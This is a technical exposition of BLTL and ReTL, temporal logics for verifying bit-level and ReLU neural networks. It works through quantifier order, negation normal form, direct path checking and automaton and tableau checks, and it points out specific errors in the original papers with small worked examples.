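Robustness and fairness are properties of the whole network, and placeholders at position 0 are enough to express them without temporal operators. Temporal operators are useful when a specification is about individual blocks but does not fix which one.

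### Every vector and some block

Consider two statements about the example network, with all four two-bit vectors in the signature:

- ∀x ∈ B². F(▷x = x): for every vector, some block leaves it unchanged.
- F(∀x ∈ B². ▷x = x): some block leaves every vector unchanged.

The formula that begins with ∀ expands into four formulas joined by "and": F(▷00 = 00), F(▷01 = 01), F(▷10 = 10) and F(▷11 = 11). Different blocks can satisfy different formulas. Block 0 leaves 00, 01 and 11 unchanged, and block 1 leaves 10 unchanged, so the whole formula is true.

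The formula that begins with F is true only if a single block works for all four vectors. Block 0 fails on 10 and block 1 fails on 11, so the formula is false for this network. A two-bit block with weights of −1 and +1 cannot compute the identity, so the formula is false for every network built from such blocks.

If ψ holds for every vector at one block, then every vector has a block where ψ holds, so F ∀x. ψ implies ∀x. F ψ. The converse fails because different vectors may satisfy ψ at different blocks. With G in place of F, the order makes no difference, because ∀x. G ψ and G ∀x. ψ both require ψ to hold for every vector at every block.

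Tao and colleagues' own example of a block-level property has this problem. Their formula is

∀x ∈ B⁴. F(x ≥ a → ▷x = a).

The paper explains the formula to mean that "there exists a block in the network that behaves as follows": for any four-bit input whose value is at least a, the output is a. This explanation requires the same block to work for every input, but the formula allows a different block for each. The formula that matches the explanation is F(∀x ∈ B⁴. (x ≥ a → ▷x = a)).

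A two-bit version shows that the difference can matter. Let a = 01, so the inputs to consider are 01 and 11. The network keeps block 0 of the example network but replaces block 1 with one whose first neuron always returns 0 and whose second computes AND. Block 0 sends 01 to 01, as required, but leaves 11 unchanged. The new block sends 11 to 01, as required, but sends 01 to 00. The formula as printed is therefore true of this network, although the property described in words is false.

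In the preprint of the same paper, Tao and colleagues also misprint ▷x = a in this formula as x = a, which removes the only reference to the network. The remaining formula means that no four-bit vector in the signature except a itself is above a, so it is true of all networks or of none. Their full version restores ▷ but keeps the order of ∀ and F.

### A fixed function between two placeholders

When one placeholder stands outside another, the definition needs a rule for choosing the block where the outer one starts. Tao and colleagues use a function called slen, which measures how many blocks a term has already used. At position i, placeholders outside a term t start with block i + slen(t). The printed definition is

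slen(b) = 0, slen(▷^k t) = slen(t) + k, slen(f(t)) = slen(t) + 1.

The last equation counts a fixed function as one block, which conflicts with another part of the paper. For example, the term ▷g(▷b), where b = 11 and g is again the function that swaps two bits, gives different results under the two rules.

Under the printed definition at position 0, the inner placeholder applies f_0 to 11 and gets 11. Swapping the bits leaves 11. slen counts one block for the inner placeholder and one for g, so the outer placeholder starts with block 2. The network has no block 2, so the outer placeholder applies the identity. The value is therefore 11, and the term never uses f_1.

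To check formulas, Tao and colleagues also define a substitution rule, which replaces the innermost placeholder with the next actual block. Substituting f_0 into ▷g(▷11) gives ▷11, since both f_0 and g leave 11 unchanged. Substituting f_1 then gives f_1(11), which is 00. Only placeholders count in determining which block comes next, so applying g does not use one up.

The conflict affects the paper's first theorem, which states that substituting f_i into an atomic constraint and moving from position i to position i + 1 preserves its truth value. Under the printed definition, the constraint ▷g(▷11) = 00 is false at position 0, but substitution turns it into ▷11 = 00, which is true at position 1.

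The extra 1 is more likely a mistake than deliberate. Changing the last equation to slen(f(t)) = slen(t) makes the two rules agree on this term. If the extra 1 were deliberate, g would take the place of block 1, and the term would describe a network with that block replaced. This reading is coherent, but it contradicts the theorem that the automaton construction depends on.

The slip has no effect unless a placeholder stands outside a fixed function. Terms such as ▷²u and e_1(▷²u) have the same value either way, and none of the properties that Tao and colleagues write out has the problematic form. But a term with only one placeholder can have it. At position 0, the printed rule evaluates ▷g(01) by sending g(01) = 10 into block 1, which returns 10, whereas ▷10 sends the same vector into block 0, which returns 01. An engineer can avoid the problem here by computing g(01) first and writing ▷10.

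### ReLU Temporal Logic

*Verifying ReLU Neural Networks from a Model Checking Perspective* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) defined BLTL's predecessor, ReLU Temporal Logic (ReTL), which describes networks with real-valued activations. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReTL uses the notation ○^k t for BLTL's ▷^k t and has the same operators X and U. Its terms can also contain sums, multiplication by a constant matrix, and single entries of a vector. Its quantifiers range over all real vectors of a given width.

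One example formula requires any input whose second feature is greater than 5 to belong to the first class, by comparing the first output score with each of the others. Local robustness for two labels similarly requires the same label's score to be at least as large as the other's throughout the region around the input. Because this formula compares scores within each output, the scores can change across the region as long as their order does not reverse. BLTL's equation between two whole outputs does not allow such changes.

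Liu and colleagues proved that an algorithm can check ReTL formulas with at most one switch between ∀ and ∃, using memory that grows at most exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. The algorithm has three main steps:

1. It uses the known weights to replace the layer and temporal operators with ordinary arithmetic. For a network of fixed depth, U becomes a finite list of alternatives.
2. It removes each ReLU by considering both cases, negative and non-negative. In either case the neuron's output is a linear expression, but h neurons can produce 2^h combinations of cases, each with its own system of linear inequalities.
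3. It checks whether some choice of values for the outer variables leaves all of these systems without a solution. For a formula of the form "for every y there is an x", such a choice is a counterexample.

Formulas without quantifiers are easy to check, since the checker only has to compute the terms. For formulas with one kind of quantifier, Liu and colleagues call the problem PSPACE-complete, but they prove only that polynomial memory is enough, not that the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE-hardness would be surprising, because a solver could decide a purely existential formula by guessing each neuron's case and checking one linear system, which would put the problem in NP.

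They justify leaving out formulas with more switches by saying that full ReTL contains Tarski arithmetic, the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication. The grammar they print doesn't allow the product of two variables, so this claim seems too strong.

The prototype checked local robustness on a network with two inputs and five hidden neurons in about a second per case. Around the input (0, 0), the property held when each input could change by up to 0.01, but failed at 0.025. In a separate experiment on how running time grew with the size of the hidden layer, the prototype took 1.02 seconds with three hidden neurons, 45.89 seconds with five and 1,547 seconds with seven. With eight, it exceeded the one-hour limit.

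That experiment was meant to check whether the first output is bounded when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. But the formula only requires that for every input x there is a number c that the output does not exceed. Every network satisfies this, since c can be the output itself. Boundedness requires one c for all inputs, so ∃c has to come before ∀x. BLTL's block-level example has the same mistake. The running times still show how much work the algorithm did, but we can't learn anything about the networks from the "true" verdicts.

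BLTL works on bits, so it replaces ReTL's matrices and sums with fixed Boolean functions and expands quantifiers over a finite signature into conjunctions. Because of this expansion, BLTL needs no procedure for reasoning about all real numbers, but a formula covers only the vectors in the signature.

Tao and colleagues also changed the treatment of terms that run past the end of the network or contain nested layer operators. In ReTL, a term that needs more layers than remain is undefined, whereas BLTL supplies identity functions for the missing layers. ReTL also has no equivalent of slen, so its definition, read literally, sends the vector in ○(○v) through the current layer twice, while ○²v uses two consecutive layers. BLTL's slen corrects this for nested placeholders, but slen's clause for fixed functions introduces a different error.

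In both logics, the engineer is responsible for making the widths match. Liu and colleagues warn that U is especially risky because the width of ○v can change from one position to the next, so a comparison that makes sense at one layer may be meaningless at another. They kept U partly because it may be needed for recurrent networks, which contain loops and so have no fixed number of steps. Liang, Liu and Song (2024) later studied such networks in *Qualitative and quantitative model checking against recurrent neural networks*.

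## Rewriting the specification in negation normal form

A BLTL formula can have a negation sign in front of any of its parts. For example, an engineer who wants no two consecutive blocks to leave the vector 10 unchanged might write

¬F((▷10 = 10) ∧ X(▷10 = 10)).

Before Tao and colleagues turn a formula into an automaton, they rewrite it in negation normal form (NNF), where negation applies only to atomic constraints. The new formula is equivalent to the old one, which means that both have the same truth value at every position of every network. In this example it is

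G((▷10 ≠ 10) ∨ X̄(▷10 ≠ 10)),

or in words, "at every position, either this block changes 10, or the next block does, or there is no next block".

### The rewriting rules

Each rule moves a negation one step inwards. The symbol ⊥ stands for the formula that is always false.

| Formula | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|
| ¬¬ψ | ψ |
| ¬⊤ | ⊥ |
| ¬(ψ ∧ χ) | ¬ψ ∨ ¬χ |
| ¬(ψ ∨ χ) | ¬ψ ∧ ¬χ |
| ¬X ψ | X̄ ¬ψ |
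| ¬X̄ ψ | X ¬ψ |
| ¬F ψ | G ¬ψ |
| ¬G ψ | F ¬ψ |
| ¬(ψ U χ) | ¬ψ R ¬χ |
| ¬(ψ R χ) | ¬ψ U ¬χ |
| ¬∀x. ψ | ∃x. ¬ψ |
| ¬∃x. ψ | ∀x. ¬ψ |
| ¬(t_1 ~ t_2) | t_1 ≁ t_2 |

The rules for ∧ and ∨ are De Morgan's laws. The quantifier rules are the same laws, because ∀ stands for a conjunction over the vectors in the signature and ∃ for a disjunction. In the last row, t_1 ≁ t_2 means that the comparison t_1 ~ t_2 fails. When ~ is equality, the usual symbol for ≁ is ≠.

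The example takes four steps, with A standing for ▷10 = 10. First, ¬F(A ∧ X A) becomes G ¬(A ∧ X A), then G(¬A ∨ ¬X A), then G(¬A ∨ X̄ ¬A). The last step replaces ¬A with ▷10 ≠ 10, which gives the formula above.

An implication contains a hidden negation, since ψ → χ stands for ¬ψ ∨ χ. In the fairness formula for the two-block network, where the first input bit is the sensitive attribute, removing the implication gives

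∀a, b ∈ B². e_1(a) = e_1(b) ∨ e_2(a) ≠ e_2(b) ∨ ▷²a = ▷²b.

The specification requires that, for each pair of inputs, the sensitive bits agree, the other bits differ, or the outputs are equal. The pair 00 and 10 fails all three conditions, so the network is unfair.

### Next at the last block

The rules for X and U depend on the end of the word. X ψ requires a next position where ψ is true, so ¬X ψ is true at i exactly when i is the last position or ¬ψ is true at i + 1. This is the condition for weak next, X̄ ¬ψ.

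In ordinary LTL, ¬X ψ is equivalent to X ¬ψ because an infinite word has no last position, so X and X̄ mean the same thing. This equivalence fails at the last block of a network. At position 1 of the two-block network, where no block follows, ¬X(▷10 = 10) is true but X(▷10 ≠ 10) is false. At position 0, both formulas are false because block 1 returns 10 unchanged. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) gives a shorter example, in which ¬X ⊤ is true only at the end of a word and X ¬⊤ is true nowhere.

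A wrong truth value at the last position can reverse the result for the whole network. The two-block network satisfies the specification given at the start of this section, because only block 1 leaves 10 unchanged. In the correct NNF, the disjunction holds at position 0 because block 0 changes 10, and at position 1 because no block follows. If X replaced X̄, both disjuncts would be false at position 1, so G would be false and a checker would wrongly reject the network.

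Full BLTL does not need weak next. As *LeanLTL* (2025), a framework for temporal logics in the proof assistant Lean, notes, X̄ ψ is equivalent to X ψ ∨ ¬X ⊤. But ¬X ⊤ is not in NNF, and no NNF formula without X̄ and R is equivalent to it. Suppose that a formula built only from ⊤, ⊥, constraints, negated constraints, ∧, ∨, X and U is true at some position of a network, and add a block that computes the identity to the end of the network. Every constraint keeps its value, because BLTL already used the identity beyond the last block. The new block only adds positions at which the operands of X and U can hold. The formula therefore stays true, whereas ¬X ⊤ becomes false at the position that used to be the last. *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (Huang and Cleaveland, 2019) likewise adds weak next and release to its logic so that every formula has a normal form.

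Their rewriting rules look the same as BLTL's, but their logic allows empty words and evaluates formulas once more after the last letter. As a result, X ⊤ is true at the last letter, and G p is false for every word if p is an atomic proposition, since p cannot hold where there is no letter. An engineer can use their rules for moving negations, but must evaluate the result with BLTL's definitions.

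### Until and release

For ψ U χ to be false at i, every candidate position j, with i ≤ j < n, has to fail. A candidate fails if χ is false at j, or if ψ is false at some earlier position k, with i ≤ k < j. If we write α for ¬ψ and β for ¬χ, the condition becomes:

for every j with i ≤ j < n, β is true at j or α is true at some k with i ≤ k < j.

This is exactly the condition for α R β. At every position up to and including the first where α is true, α has not been true earlier, so β must be true. At later positions, the condition holds whether or not β is true.

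*On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines release by a different but equivalent condition. β must be true at every position from i to some position j that either satisfies α or is the last in the word.

For example, (▷11 = 11) U (▷10 = 11) is false of the two-block network, because neither block returns 11 on 10. Its negation is therefore true, and the rules rewrite it as (▷11 ≠ 11) R (▷10 ≠ 11). The right-hand constraint is true at both positions, and the left-hand one becomes true at position 1, where block 1 sends 11 to 00.

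The rules for F and G are special cases of the rules for U and R. F ψ stands for ⊤ U ψ, so its negation is ⊥ R ¬ψ. Since ⊥ is never true, ¬ψ must hold to the end of the word, which is what G ¬ψ means.

### Negated comparisons

BLTL compares vectors bit by bit, so the negation of a ≤ b is not equivalent to a > b, although it would be for numbers. A single bit of a that exceeds the corresponding bit of b makes a ≤ b false, but a > b holds only if every bit of a exceeds the corresponding bit of b.

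At position 1 of the two-block network, ▷10 has the value 10. The formula ¬(▷10 ≤ 01) is true there because the first bit of 10 is greater than the first bit of 01. But ▷10 > 01 is false because the second bit of 10 is less than the second bit of 01. Rewriting the first formula as the second can again reverse a verdict. The formula F ¬(▷10 ≤ 01) is true of the network because of block 1, while F(▷10 > 01) is false.

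Mistakenly replacing ¬(a ≤ b) with a > b is harmless for single bits, but not for longer vectors. Of the 16 ordered pairs of two-bit vectors, nine satisfy a ≤ b and the other seven satisfy its negation, but only one, a = 11 and b = 00, satisfies a > b. For vectors of k bits, 4^k − 3^k pairs satisfy the negation, and still only one satisfies a > b.

The negated comparisons therefore have to remain as atomic constraints of their own:

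| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| a ≠ b | Some bit differs between a and b |
| a ≰ b | Some bit is 1 in a and 0 in b |
| a ≱ b | Some bit is 0 in a and 1 in b |
| a ≮ b | Some bit is 1 in a or 0 in b |
| a ≯ b | Some bit is 0 in a or 1 in b |

Tao and colleagues define ≁ in this way. Their grammar for formulas lists only the five positive comparisons, so a program that follows it literally has no symbol for the negated ones. These are easy to add, because the program only has to compute both terms, compare them as usual and reverse the answer.

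If the signature includes functions that extract single bits, the rewriting can also avoid negated comparisons entirely. For two-bit vectors, a ≰ b is equivalent to e_1(a) > e_1(b) ∨ e_2(a) > e_2(b). This needs one disjunct per bit, so a comparison of 100-bit vectors becomes a disjunction of 100 constraints. Replacing ≰ with > is correct only under a different ordering, for instance when a solver treats the vectors as integers.

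### Expanding until and release

Once a formula is in NNF, two equivalences, known as expansion laws, split U and R into a condition on the current block and a condition on the next position:

ψ U χ ≡ χ ∨ (ψ ∧ X(ψ U χ))

ψ R χ ≡ χ ∧ (ψ ∨ X̄(ψ R χ))

By the law for U, an "until" formula is true exactly when χ is true now, or ψ is true now and the formula is true at the next position. Substituting ⊤ for ψ gives F χ ≡ χ ∨ X F χ. By the law for R, a "release" formula is true exactly when χ is true now and either ψ is true now or the formula is true at the next position, if there is one. Substituting ⊥ for ψ gives G χ ≡ χ ∧ X̄ G χ.

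The law for R follows from the law for U. By definition, ψ R χ is ¬(¬ψ U ¬χ). Expanding the U gives

¬(¬χ ∨ (¬ψ ∧ X(¬ψ U ¬χ))),

and De Morgan's laws turn this into χ ∧ (ψ ∨ ¬X(¬ψ U ¬χ)). The rule for ¬X then produces X̄ ¬(¬ψ U ¬χ), which is X̄(ψ R χ).

The next operator in this law has to be weak because of the last block. At position 1 of the two-block network, G(▷10 = 10) is true, since block 1 leaves 10 unchanged and no block follows. The law gives the same result, since ▷10 = 10 is true and X̄ G(▷10 = 10) is true because position 1 is the last. With X in place of X̄, the second conjunct would be false at the last position of every network. Every formula G φ, even G ⊤, would then be false there, and so at every earlier position.

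In general, using X in the law for release would add the requirement that ψ eventually becomes true. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) treats release with this requirement as a separate operator, strong release. If the law for U used X̄, χ would no longer have to become true when ψ held to the end. Every network would then satisfy F χ, whatever χ was.

Both laws hold at positions 0 to n − 1, but not beyond. At position n, F ⊤ is false because no positions remain for U to range over, but its expansion ⊤ ∨ X F ⊤ is true. Tao and colleagues define equivalence over every natural number i, so strictly speaking they should have restricted it to positions in the word.

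### Working with sets of formulas

Tao and colleagues check formulas with an automaton or a tableau, a tree of formulas that the checker breaks down step by step. In both, the checker keeps a set of formulas that must all be true at the current position. If the set contains ψ ∧ χ, the checker adds both ψ and χ. If the set contains ψ ∨ χ, the checker adds one of them and tries the other if that choice fails. It replaces U and R by their expansions, and it puts any formula after X or X̄ into the set for the next position.

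These rules apply only to formulas in the set. If F ψ is in the set, the checker has to find a position where ψ is true. F ψ may also be true when it is not in the set, but the checker does not need to establish that.

A formula such as ¬F ψ does not fit this scheme. If a checker with one-directional rules treated ¬F ψ as satisfied whenever F ψ was absent from the set, it could wrongly accept ¬F(▷10 = 10) for the two-block network by leaving F(▷10 = 10) out of the set at both positions. No rule would require it to check block 1, which returns 10 unchanged. Zhu, Pu and Vardi (2019) give a counterexample of the same form in *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation*, with an atom that is false at the first step and true at the second.

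To handle such negations correctly, the checker would have to treat a formula's absence from a set as a claim that the formula is false, and check that claim. Each set would then assign true or false to every part of the specification, and every rule would have to hold in both directions. For example, ψ ∨ χ would have to be in the set exactly when ψ or χ was.

NNF avoids this. The formula becomes G(▷10 ≠ 10), which the checker expands at each position. It passes at position 0 and fails at position 1, so the checker correctly rejects it. Zhu and colleagues prove that one-directional rules are enough for LTLf formulas in NNF, because all the remaining operators are monotonic. This means that if some of a formula's parts become true and none becomes false, the formula cannot change from true to false. Leaving a true formula out of the set therefore cannot make a false specification look true.

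NNF also lets the checker handle the last block with one test. After the checker has expanded everything at the last position, the set contains only constraints and formulas that begin with X or X̄. If any formula begins with X, this choice of disjuncts fails, because there is no next position. Otherwise, the checker discards the formulas that begin with X̄, which are already true, and evaluates the constraints.

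At position 1 of the two-block network, the specification from the start of this section expands to a disjunction, (▷10 ≠ 10) ∨ X̄(▷10 ≠ 10), together with X̄ G(…). The left disjunct is false, but if the checker chooses the right one, the set contains only formulas that begin with X̄, so the specification passes. The formula (▷01 = 01) U (▷11 = 11) fails at the same position. Block 1 sends 11 to 00, so the checker cannot satisfy the right-hand constraint. It would instead have to satisfy both ▷01 = 01, which is true, and X((▷01 = 01) U (▷11 = 11)), which is false at the last block.

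### When NNF is unnecessary, and what it costs

A program that evaluates the formula directly on a known network does not need NNF. It computes the truth value of each part of the formula at each position and reverses that value wherever ¬ appears. For ¬F(▷10 = 10), the constraint is true at position 1, so F(▷10 = 10) is true at position 0 and the program returns false.

NNF does not necessarily make a tool faster either. Zhu and colleagues collected 5,690 formulas to compare ways of turning LTLf into automata. When they translated the formulas into first-order logic, it made no measurable difference whether the formulas were in NNF or in a form that keeps ¬ and uses only X and U as temporal operators, though the second form did slightly better, if anything.

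The rewriting itself is cheap. Xiao and colleagues note that it takes linear time for LTLf, and the BLTL rules have the same structure. This depends on having R as an operator, as *LTL Semantic Tableaux and Alternating ω-automata via Linear Factors* (2017) points out for ordinary LTL. Without R, but with G, the negation of ψ U χ would be

G ¬χ ∨ (¬χ U (¬ψ ∧ ¬χ)),

which contains ¬χ three times. If χ were itself an "until" formula, each copy would triple again. With ten such formulas nested on the right, the innermost part would appear 3^10 = 59,049 times. With R, it appears once.

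Equivalences are an exception to linear growth. BLTL has no symbol for "if and only if", but an engineer can write ψ ↔ χ as (ψ ∧ χ) ∨ (¬ψ ∧ ¬χ), which contains each side twice. Ten nested equivalences therefore produce 1,024 copies of the innermost formula. A program can avoid most of this growth by storing each distinct subformula once, because each copy is either the original subformula or its negation.

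Expanding the quantifiers can enlarge the specification far more than rewriting it in NNF does. With 1,000 input vectors in the signature, the two quantifiers in the fairness formula produce a million copies of the formula inside them. If the engineer moves the negations inwards before expanding the quantifiers, the program rewrites one formula instead of a million.

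## Running the check on a given network

Once the network is written as a word f_0, …, f_(n−1) and the specification as a BLTL formula φ, the check must decide whether φ is true at position 0. If every block is known and the specification lists its vectors, a program can compute the truth values directly. Tao and colleagues use two other procedures, which they designed for synthesis, where the blocks are unknown. One turns the formula into an automaton that reads the network block by block. The other builds a tableau, which constructs only the parts of the automaton that a particular check needs. As printed, both give wrong verdicts on some temporal formulas because they treat the end of the network differently from the definition of BLTL.

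In the example below, A stands for ▷11 = 11 and B for ▷10 = 10. The formula A U B then means that some block returns 10 unchanged and every block before it returns 11 unchanged. This formula is true of the two-block network.

### Direct evaluation

Direct evaluation fills in a table with a row for each subformula and a column for each position. The expansion laws express the value of a temporal formula at position i using only values at i and i + 1, so the program starts with the last column and works back to position 0. It fills each column from the shortest subformulas to the longest.

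```
value(t, i):      gives a vector and the number of the next unused block
    t = b         return b, i
    t = g(s)      v, j := value(s, i);  return g(v), j
    t = ▷^k s     v, j := value(s, i)
                  repeat k times:
                      if j < n then v := f_j(v)
                      j := j + 1
                  return v, j

check(φ):
    for i := n−1 down to 0:
        for each subformula ψ of φ, shortest first:
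            ψ = ⊤          T[ψ, i] := true
            ψ = t1 ~ t2    T[ψ, i] := (vector of t1 at i) ~ (vector of t2 at i)
            ψ = ¬α         T[ψ, i] := not T[α, i]
            ψ = α ∨ β      T[ψ, i] := T[α, i] or T[β, i]
            ψ = X α        T[ψ, i] := i < n−1 and T[α, i+1]
            ψ = α U β      T[ψ, i] := T[β, i] or
                                      (T[α, i] and i < n−1 and T[ψ, i+1])
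    return T[φ, 0]
```

The other operators are abbreviations, so they don't need separate lines. In `value`, applying a fixed function g does not use up a block, following the corrected reading of slen. The test `j < n` keeps the vector unchanged once no blocks remain.

| Subformula | Position 1 | Position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A: ▷11 = 11 | False, since f_1 returns 00 | True |
| B: ▷10 = 10 | True | False, since f_0 returns 01 |
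| A U B | True, because B is true | True, because A is true and A U B is true at position 1 |

The program applied a block to a vector four times here. Evaluating a term with k placeholders takes at most k block applications at each position, so if the terms of φ contain K placeholders in total, the program needs at most K·n applications. It often needs far fewer, because it can evaluate a repeated term once and store the result, and because a constraint outside all temporal operators matters only at position 0.

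Tao and colleagues' robustness specifications compare the output on one image with the outputs on 100 sampled neighbours. For their 100-32-10 network, at most 101 vectors pass through two blocks, which takes 202 block evaluations. Block 0 compares 3,200 pairs of bits for each vector and block 1 compares 320, so the check takes at most about 356,000 single-bit comparisons, plus the counting. A fairness specification with 1,000 pairs of inputs takes at most 4,000 block evaluations on a two-block network.

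Evaluating a temporal formula on one finite word is called path checking. *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)* (Markey and Schnoebelen, 2003) considers several extended temporal logics and finds that specialised algorithms can usually solve the problem efficiently. *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (Bundala and Ouaknine, 2013) describes the same kind of table as above and notes that it gives a polynomial-time algorithm. According to *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (Kuhtz and Finkbeiner, 2012), the backward pass updates each subformula in constant time per step, so the total time is quadratic in the sum of the formula's size and the path's length.

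These results assume that the truth values of the atomic facts are known at every position. For BLTL, the program must also compute these values by evaluating the blocks. This doesn't change the conclusion, since each evaluation takes time proportional to the size of the block.

Kuhtz and Finkbeiner also proved that path checking parallelises well. They put the formula in negation normal form, expand it over the whole path to get a Boolean circuit without NOT gates, and evaluate the circuit in a number of parallel rounds that grows slowly with its size. This method depends on the absence of NOT gates. Bundala and Ouaknine show that adding exclusive-or to the logic makes path checking P-complete, so an equally parallel algorithm is unlikely to exist, although the table still works. Parallel path checking hardly matters for a network of two or three blocks, because almost all the work is in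 evaluating the blocks, and a program can already do that for different input vectors in parallel.

### Carrying a constraint past a block

The automaton and the tableau read the network forwards. At position 0, a constraint such as ▷²10 = ▷10 refers to a block that neither has read yet, so both must record what remains of the constraint after each block.

Tao and colleagues run the check with a substitution rule for placeholders, which they call application. They write γ[f] for the result of applying a block function f to a constraint γ. A term without placeholders stays the same. Applying f_0 to ▷²10 = ▷10 gives ▷01 = 01, because f_0 sends 10 to 01. Applying f_1 to that gives 01 = 01, which is true. Once neither side has any placeholders, one more application turns the constraint into ⊤ or ⊥.

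Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For i < n, γ is true at position i exactly when γ[f_i] is true at position i + 1.
- For i ≥ n, γ is true at position i exactly when γ↓ is true, where γ↓ is γ with every remaining placeholder replaced by the identity function.

The first statement holds because the application doesn't change the value of a term ▷^k b. At position i, that value comes from passing b through f_i, f_(i+1), …, f_(i+k−1). The application replaces the term with ▷^(k−1) b′, where b′ = f_i(b). At position i + 1, the new term's value comes from passing b′ through the remaining blocks, f_(i+1), …, f_(i+k−1), which gives the same result. The statement about γ↓ follows from the rule that every block from position n onwards is the identity. Replacing placeholders like this is called collapsing the constraint.

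The theorem needs the correction to slen, because the printed clause skips a block after each fixed function. The printed application rule also lacks a case for terms such as ▷g(10), where a fixed function acts directly on a constant. A program should compute g(10) first and then apply the block to the result.

### The automaton

Tao and colleagues build the automaton for φ using sets of formulas in negation normal form. A set is closed if it obeys the one-directional rules from the previous section for ∧, ∨, U and R.

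- **States.** Every closed set of formulas drawn from φ and its subformulas, including the expansions, is a state.
- **Initial states.** A state is initial if it contains φ.
- **Transitions.** From a state without ⊥, the letter f leads to every closed set that contains ψ for each X ψ or X̄ ψ in the state, and γ[f] for each constraint γ in the state. A state with ⊥ has no transitions.
- **Accepting states.** A state is accepting if it contains neither ⊥ nor any formula that begins with X, and all its constraints are true after collapsing.

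The automaton is nondeterministic because a disjunction allows a choice, so one letter can lead to several states. It accepts a word if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state. The sequence below is one example for A U B on the two-block network, with the expansions omitted.

| State | Main formulas | Effect of the next letter |
|---|---|---|
| q_0 | A U B, ▷11 = 11, X(A U B) | f_0 turns ▷11 = 11 into 11 = 11 and carries A U B forward |
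| q_1 | A U B, ▷10 = 10, 11 = 11 | f_1 turns ▷10 = 10 into 10 = 10, and 11 = 11 into ⊤ |
| q_2 | 10 = 10, ⊤ | No letter remains, and the state is accepting |

Choosing B at q_0 would put 01 = 10 into q_1 and ⊥ into q_2, so that run fails. One successful run is enough.

Even this short run uses states that the printed definition doesn't allow. Under that definition, states contain only subformulas of φ and their expansions, but 11 = 11 and 10 = 10 are not subformulas of A U B and appear only when the automaton applies a block. The state set therefore has to include every constraint that can result from applying block functions to a constraint in φ. The vectors in these new constraints may be missing from the signature. The signature must also include the block functions, because the automaton's alphabet consists of the signature's functions.

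The larger state set is still finite, because there are only finitely many vectors of each width. For two-bit vectors, a constraint with at most k placeholders on either side has at most 16k further forms, apart from ⊤ and ⊥. Realistic widths allow far more. In the 100-32-10 network, applying block 0 to ▷²a = ▷²b gives a constraint ▷a′ = ▷b′, where a′ and b′ are 32-bit vectors, so there are 2^64 possible pairs. A given network produces only one of them, but an automaton that reads every possible network needs states for them all.

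Tao and colleagues don't count these additional forms. They say the number of states is exponential in the length of the formula and conclude that building the automaton explicitly would take too much computation. Later in the paper they call the same number doubly exponential. The first figure is right for the set of states as printed, since each state is a set of subformulas. Making such an automaton deterministic usually adds a second exponential. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives a doubly exponential blow-up for translating plain LTLf into deterministic automata.

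Tao and colleagues claim in Theorem 2 that N satisfies φ exactly when the automaton accepts the word f_0, …, f_(n−1). The theorem is the counterpart of the known result for plain LTLf, which *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) restates for non-empty traces.

### The tableau

A tableau avoids building the whole automaton. It is a tree in which each node holds a position and a set of formulas that must all be true there. The root holds position 0 and the formula φ. Each rule produces a child node.

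| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| And | Replaces ψ ∧ χ with ψ and χ |
| Or-1, Or-2 | Replaces ψ ∨ χ with ψ (Or-1) or with χ (Or-2) |
| Until, Release | Replaces the formula with its expansion |
| True, False | Replaces a constraint without placeholders with ⊤ or ⊥ |
| Modal | Moves to the next position, applies the current block to the constraints, and removes the leading X or X̄ from the other formulas |

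Only the Modal rule changes the position, and it can be applied to a node only when no other rule applies. A path is successful if no node on it contains ⊥, its last node has no formula that begins with X, and the constraints in that node are true after collapsing. According to Theorem 3, N satisfies φ exactly when the tree has a successful path.

For A U B, the search runs as follows if it always tries Or-1 first.

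| Position | Formulas | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A U B | Until |
| 0 | B ∨ (A ∧ X(A U B)) | Or-1 |
| 0 | B | Modal, with f_0(10) = 01 |
| 1 | 01 = 10 | False gives ⊥, so go back and use Or-2 |
| 0 | A ∧ X(A U B) | And |
| 0 | A, X(A U B) | Modal, with f_0(11) = 11 |
| 1 | 11 = 11, A U B | True, then Until |
| 1 | ⊤, B ∨ (A ∧ X(A U B)) | Or-1 |
| 1 | ⊤, B | Modal, with f_1(10) = 10 |
| 2 | 10 = 10 | The path succeeds |

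The tableau applied a block three times, compared with four for direct evaluation, because it never needed the value of ▷11 at position 1.

The definition is inconsistent about where a path ends, placing the leaves of the tree at position n − 1 but defining a successful leaf as one at position n. The search above continues to position n, as Tao and colleagues do in their proof of Theorem 3. A search that stopped at n − 1 and collapsed the constraints there would never apply the last block. The false constraint ▷²11 = 11 would pass on the two-block network, because block 0 returns 11 and collapsing would treat block 1 as the identity, although block 1 returns 00.

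### One position too many

An automaton that reads n letters passes through n + 1 states, one before the first letter and one after each letter. Tao and colleagues interpret state q_i as the set of formulas that must be true at position i. The last state, q_n, therefore describes a position outside the word, although BLTL's temporal operators range only over positions 0 to n − 1.

The formula X X ⊤ shows the effect. It requires two positions after position 0, so it is false of a two-block network. The automaton starts in state {X X ⊤}, moves to {X ⊤} on f_0, and then moves to {⊤} on f_1. The last state contains no formula that begins with X, so the automaton accepts.

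The formula F(▷10 = 10 ∧ ▷11 = 11) requires a single block that returns both 10 and 11 unchanged. Neither block does this, because block 0 changes 10 and block 1 changes 11. But the automaton can postpone the requirement twice and put both constraints into q_2. There they reduce to 10 = 10 and 11 = 11, which are true, so the automaton wrongly accepts the network.

The check can also wrongly reject a network. The network here, in which no block follows block 1, satisfies the previous section's specification that no two consecutive blocks leave 10 unchanged. The automaton still carries ▷10 ≠ 10 into q_2, collapses it to 10 ≠ 10 and rejects.

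| Formula | Value by the semantics | Printed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| (▷11 = 11) U (▷10 = 10) | True | Accepts |
| X X ⊤ | False | Accepts |
| F(▷10 = 10 ∧ ▷11 = 11) | False | Accepts |
| X̄ X̄ ⊥ | True | Rejects |
| G((▷10 ≠ 10) ∨ X̄(▷10 ≠ 10)) | True | Rejects |

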